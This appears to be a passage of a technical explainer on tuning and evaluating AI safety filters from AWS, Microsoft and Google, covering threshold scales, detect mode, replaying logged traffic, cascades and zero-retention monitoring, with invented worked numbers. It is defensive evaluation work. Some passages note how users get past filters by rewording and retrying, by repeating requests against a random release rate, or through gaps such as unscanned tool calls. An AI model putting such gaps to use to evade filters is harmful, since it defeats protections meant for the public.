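Bedrock Guardrails, a filter from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high, separately for categories such as hate, violence and misconduct. The customer sets a strength for each category. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a strength of High blocks text rated low, medium or high, while a strength of Low blocks only text rated high.

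Microsoft's filters run in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and use classifiers from its Azure AI Content Safety service. They rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default threshold for both prompts and responses.

Google Cloud's filters for Gemini score each response from 0 to 1 for probability and severity of harm in each of four categories. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default method for programs blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. Google's web console uses only the probability score, so equivalent settings can block different responses in the two places. Google also offers Model Armor, a separate filter that screens prompts and responses.

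| Filter | Strictest setting | Loosest setting that blocks | Default | Recording without blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | High | Low | Customer chooses | Detect mode |
| Microsoft Foundry | Low | High | Medium | Annotate, with approval for the four harm categories |
| Gemini filters | Block low and above | Block only high | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Block none, a restricted setting |

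"High" is thus the strictest setting at AWS and the loosest at Microsoft. One Microsoft page correctly says that the Low threshold flags everything of low severity and above, but it mistakenly labels Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive". A customer who relied on those labels could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it. Sending a few test prompts of known severity after each change would reveal the mistake.

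Confidence and severity are also different quantities. A mild but unmistakable insult could get high confidence from AWS, which blocks it even at the Low strength, but low severity from Microsoft, which lets it through by default. An ambiguous sentence that might be a threat to kill could get low confidence from AWS but high severity from Microsoft. A customer who switches cloud companies therefore can't reuse the same thresholds.

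Microsoft combines categories under the "any fires" rule, blocking a request if the content exceeds the threshold in any one category. The filter checks four categories in both the prompt and the response, so a customer has eight thresholds. If each check had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, the whole filter would block about 0.8% of harmless exchanges.

With only three blocking levels per category, the customer may be unable to reach a chosen false positive rate. If blocking at medium flags 0.05% of harmless traffic and blocking at low flags 2%, no setting gives a rate between the two. Numeric scores, which Gemini's filters return, would allow finer thresholds. The detection record in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* gives only one of four confidence levels.

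### Recording a detection without blocking

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example of detect mode. A customer sets the violence filter to High and its action to none. When a text gets a low-confidence rating for violence, the record shows the detection, but the text goes through. A customer who doesn't want to block such texts can try Medium and turn on blocking once the results look right.

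AWS recommends detect mode for analysing false positives and false negatives, but people still have to label the texts to find either. Because a filter in detect mode blocks nothing, it is safer to keep the current filter blocking and run the candidate on a copy of the traffic, in a shadow deployment like Anthropic's.

Microsoft restricts this kind of test. Its filters can return "annotations", which show the severity in each category and whether the filter blocked the content. A customer needs approval to switch off blocking in the four harm categories while keeping the annotations. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones. Annotation without blocking isn't available for agents, which are models that act through tools.

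Customers without approval can still test a stricter threshold. At the default setting, Microsoft's annotations also report low-severity content, which the filter lets through. The ordinary log therefore shows what the filter would have blocked with the threshold set to low.

Gemini's default filter setting, Off, returns no scores, so a customer who never changed it has no scores to compare later. "Block none" returns scores without blocking, but Google doesn't offer it to everyone. For other customers, the closest setting is "block only high", which should still return scores for everything it lets through. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode, but customers have to select it because the default mode inspects and blocks. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* also describes an option to log every prompt, response and detector result.

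### Replaying stored traffic

Detect mode tests a configuration on new traffic. Replay can test any number of configurations on old traffic if the operator has stored enough about each exchange:

- the full input, including earlier turns and any documents the model read
- the response
- the raw score from every detector that ran, and a note of any that didn't
- the versions of the detectors and the model
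- the thresholds, the rule that combined the scores and the action taken
- the time, the product and a code for the account.

An operator can work out the effect of new thresholds or weights from stored scores alone. To test a new detector, the operator has to run it on the text itself, using the same parts of the text it would check in use. Microsoft's filters, for example, check only the latest user message for the four harm categories, so a replay that sent them the whole conversation would test them on text they don't normally check.

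Suppose an operator replays a candidate filter over 1,000,000 exchanges and reviewers label every exchange on which it disagrees with the current one:

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 700 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Candidate only | 600 | 20 | 580 |
| Current filter only | 300 | 5 | 295 |
| Neither | 998,400 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |

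Reviewers can skip the exchanges on which the filters agree, because those can't change the difference between them. The candidate catches 20 − 5 = 15 more harmful exchanges and makes 580 − 295 = 285 more false blocks. An approximate 95% interval for each difference is

(candidate only − current only) ± 1.96 × √(candidate only + current only)

This gives the candidate 5 to 25 extra catches and 227 to 343 extra false blocks. That is about 19 extra false blocks per extra catch, but the true ratio could be from 11 to 55. We can't calculate either filter's recall from the labels, because the harm that both filters miss is in the last row, which wasn't reviewed.

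If the current filter has numeric scores, the operator should, for a fair comparison, lower its threshold until it also makes 285 more false blocks. If it then catches 15 more harmful exchanges too, there is no reason to switch.

The intervals assume that the exchanges are independent. If 12 of the 20 new catches came from one account, the comparison without that account would be 8 against 5, which is compatible with no difference. The operator can count accounts instead of exchanges, or repeatedly resample the accounts and see how much the result varies.

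Raucle, a company that sells a prompt scanner, released a replay tool in May 2026. *What Would Have Happened?* (Raucle, 2026) demonstrates the tool by rescanning three prompts under strict rules after they had passed under permissive ones. The tool reports one as newly blocked, one as newly raising an alert and one as unchanged, and it names the rule responsible for each change. It also counts prompts it couldn't replay because the text was missing, which is important because those prompts may differ from the rest. Raucle says that no other vendor of such filters offers this kind of replay.

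Raucle's advice on reading the results is partly wrong. It suggests that if a stricter setting newly blocks some prompts and newly allows none, it catches more "without breaking anything you cared about". But any of the newly blocked prompts could be harmless. And raising the strictness of a threshold on the same detector never newly allows a prompt, so every such change would pass this test. Elsewhere in the same post, Raucle gives better advice, which is to check the newly blocked prompts for harmless traffic.

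### Responses that nobody received

Operators can test a stricter filter on logged traffic more fully than a looser one. The log contains the complete exchanges that a stricter filter would have blocked, but it lacks the responses that the current filter prevented and a looser one might have allowed. For example, Microsoft returns an error when it blocks a prompt, and Google clears the text of a blocked response.

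In the example, the candidate would release five harmful prompts that the current filter blocks. If the model would have refused four of them, switching would let through one harmful answer instead of five. The log has no responses to these prompts, so it can't show how many the model would have refused, and a detector that reads responses has nothing to score. Raucle's tool has the same limit because it reruns the scanner without calling the language model.

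An operator can fill the gap by running the blocked prompts through the same version of the model and scoring the responses without showing them to users. Cognetti and Krishnamachari could compare their gates because they had stored a response to every prompt, including those a gate would have blocked. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so several responses per prompt give a better estimate. An agent needs to be tested in a simulated environment, or it could send real emails or delete real files.

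A generated response about weapons may itself be dangerous. The operator can delete it after scoring and keep only the scores, or choose not to generate it. Even a perfect set of withheld responses covers only one turn, because nobody knows what the user would have asked next.

### Scores that a cascade never produced

In a cascade, the second detector scores only what the first one escalates. The operator can therefore tell from the logs what would happen if it escalated less, but not what would happen if it escalated more or how the second detector would perform alone.

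Running every detector on a random share of traffic fills part of this gap. In the running example, the cascade with detector A's lowered threshold passes about 5% of exchanges to detector B. Also sending B a random 1% of the rest adds about 9,500 exchanges, roughly a fifth more than B already processes. If B flags ten of them, it would flag about 1,000 of all the exchanges that A currently clears, since each sampled exchange represents 100. This estimate is good enough for planning compute and false alarms, but not for measuring recall, because the sample would most likely contain neither of the two harmful exchanges that A misses.

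The same gap can arise when a filter doesn't check one part of the traffic. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on its underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no control for violence in tool calls, Foundry doesn't scan those calls for violence, so a later replay has no violence grades for them, even if the model's guardrail was strict.

### Users who try again

A replay of stored requests doesn't show how users would react to being blocked. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful requests, and everyone it blocks rewords the request and tries up to twice more. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, about 49% of users who send a harmful request eventually succeed. A replay over traffic without those retries would measure only the 80% recall.

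Retries also distort the count of false blocks. If a nurse words one harmless question four ways and the filter blocks each one, the log shows four false blocks. With a looser filter that allowed the first wording, the nurse would have sent only one request. Counting a block and the retries that follow it as one episode reduces this error.

A live experiment is more reliable. The operator randomly assigns accounts to the old or the new configuration and compares the two groups over several weeks. It should assign accounts rather than individual requests, because otherwise a blocked user could get the other configuration by retrying.

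### Replaying the past with today's detector

When a provider has changed its detector, running the current version over last month's prompts shows what it would flag in similar traffic from now on, so this is the right test for choosing a new configuration. The test can't show whether a stricter setting would have stopped an incident last month, because the old detector may have scored the exchange differently. To find that out, the operator needs the original detector or its stored scores.

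Google's policy is not to update the configurable filter for a Gemini version it has already released, so a customer can repeat an old test for as long as that version remains available. With other services, storing every raw score when it is produced is safer than relying on being able to compute it later.

### Letting a random share through

Payment companies have the same problem as operators of safety filters. When a fraud detector blocks a card payment, the company never learns whether the payment was genuine. Some companies therefore let through a small random share of the payments the detector would otherwise block. Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent payments within a few weeks, which gives the company the missing labels.

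The chance of release can depend on the score, as long as the company records it and weights each released payment by 1 divided by that chance. This is inverse-probability weighting, the method used above for transcripts that reviewers sampled at unequal rates. Here the random choice determines what happens to the payment, and not just whether someone reads about it afterwards. In this invented week, the detector scores payments from 0 to 100 and would block everything above 50:

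| Score | Would be blocked | Chance of release | Released | Genuine | Each stands for | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 420 | 10 | 4,200 |
| Above 70 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 4 | 100 | 400 |

An estimated 4,600 of the 10,000 payments are genuine, so the detector's precision is 54%. Without the weights, the precision estimate would be only 34%, with 424 genuine payments out of 640, because the company released far more of the borderline payments. The estimate for the higher band is rough because it is based on only four genuine payments, and the true number could be from about 110 to 950.

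The company can now estimate the effect of a threshold it has never used. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 would let through about 4,200 more genuine payments a week and about 1,800 more fraudulent ones. The company couldn't have made this estimate if it had released no payments scoring between 50 and 70.

The experiment lets through 180 + 36 = 216 fraudulent payments. At an average of $50 each, these cost the company $10,800, which it can budget for and refund. It may easily earn this back from the genuine payments it stops blocking.

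An operator can use the same method for mild harms, such as borderline insults or violence in fiction, where false blocks are the main worry. Foundry lets a program name a guardrail for each request, overriding the usual one. A customer's program could therefore choose the guardrail at random, keep the same choice for each account, and record the probability of that choice. Reviewers would have to label the released exchanges, since chat users don't file anything like a card dispute.

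### Why grave harms rule out random release

Releasing even 1% of blocked requests is unacceptable when the harm could be grave. The service in the drift example receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 800 of the harmful ones. If those requests were for help with biological weapons, a 1% release rate would let eight through every day. The operator couldn't undo or limit the damage, and might never learn that it had happened.

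Attackers could also exploit the release rate. Someone who made the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. Making the choice once per account helps, but an attacker can open more accounts.

Withheld responses provide much of the same information without giving anyone the answer. An operator can also test stricter handling by sending a random share of exchanges just below the threshold to a stronger detector or a human reviewer. For borderline exchanges, it could compare two protective actions, such as blocking the exchange and answering with a weaker model, if that model couldn't provide dangerous help. None of these tests requires the operator to let through a request it believes is dangerous.

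### When the operator can't keep the text

Replay requires stored conversations, and many businesses have contracts that forbid storing them. Under zero data retention, the provider discards each prompt and response after handling it. If the contract allows the provider to keep detector scores, the provider can still use them to test new thresholds and weights for the detectors that ran. However, it can test a new detector only on live traffic, and reviewers have no text to label.

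Anthropic made an exception to these contracts when it released Fable 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, including on other companies' clouds, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter.

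After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data except for flagged conversations and those it must keep by law. A replay over older traffic would therefore include almost nothing that the original detectors missed. A new detector would seem to catch nothing new, as in the earlier example of a collection built from two detectors' own flags. Operators with such a rule need to run their comparisons before the data is deleted.

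Many regulated businesses couldn't accept even 30 days of retention. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep its conversations in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention, so it had none of those conversations to replay.

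In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the monitoring system entered public beta in November. Each detection produces a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own cloud.

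OpenAI has tested a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Customers can store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under keys they control.

These systems keep the text that a replay needs but change who can label the results. An automated system could run two detectors over a bank's stored conversations and count the disagreements, but only the bank's staff could read them and decide which detector was right. The bank would know its false alarms well but might see very few harmful cases. Anthropic would see neither unless customers shared their labels, so it would have to tune its filters mostly on traffic from elsewhere. A threshold chosen that way may produce a different false positive rate at the bank,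 as the gap between WildChat and production showed.
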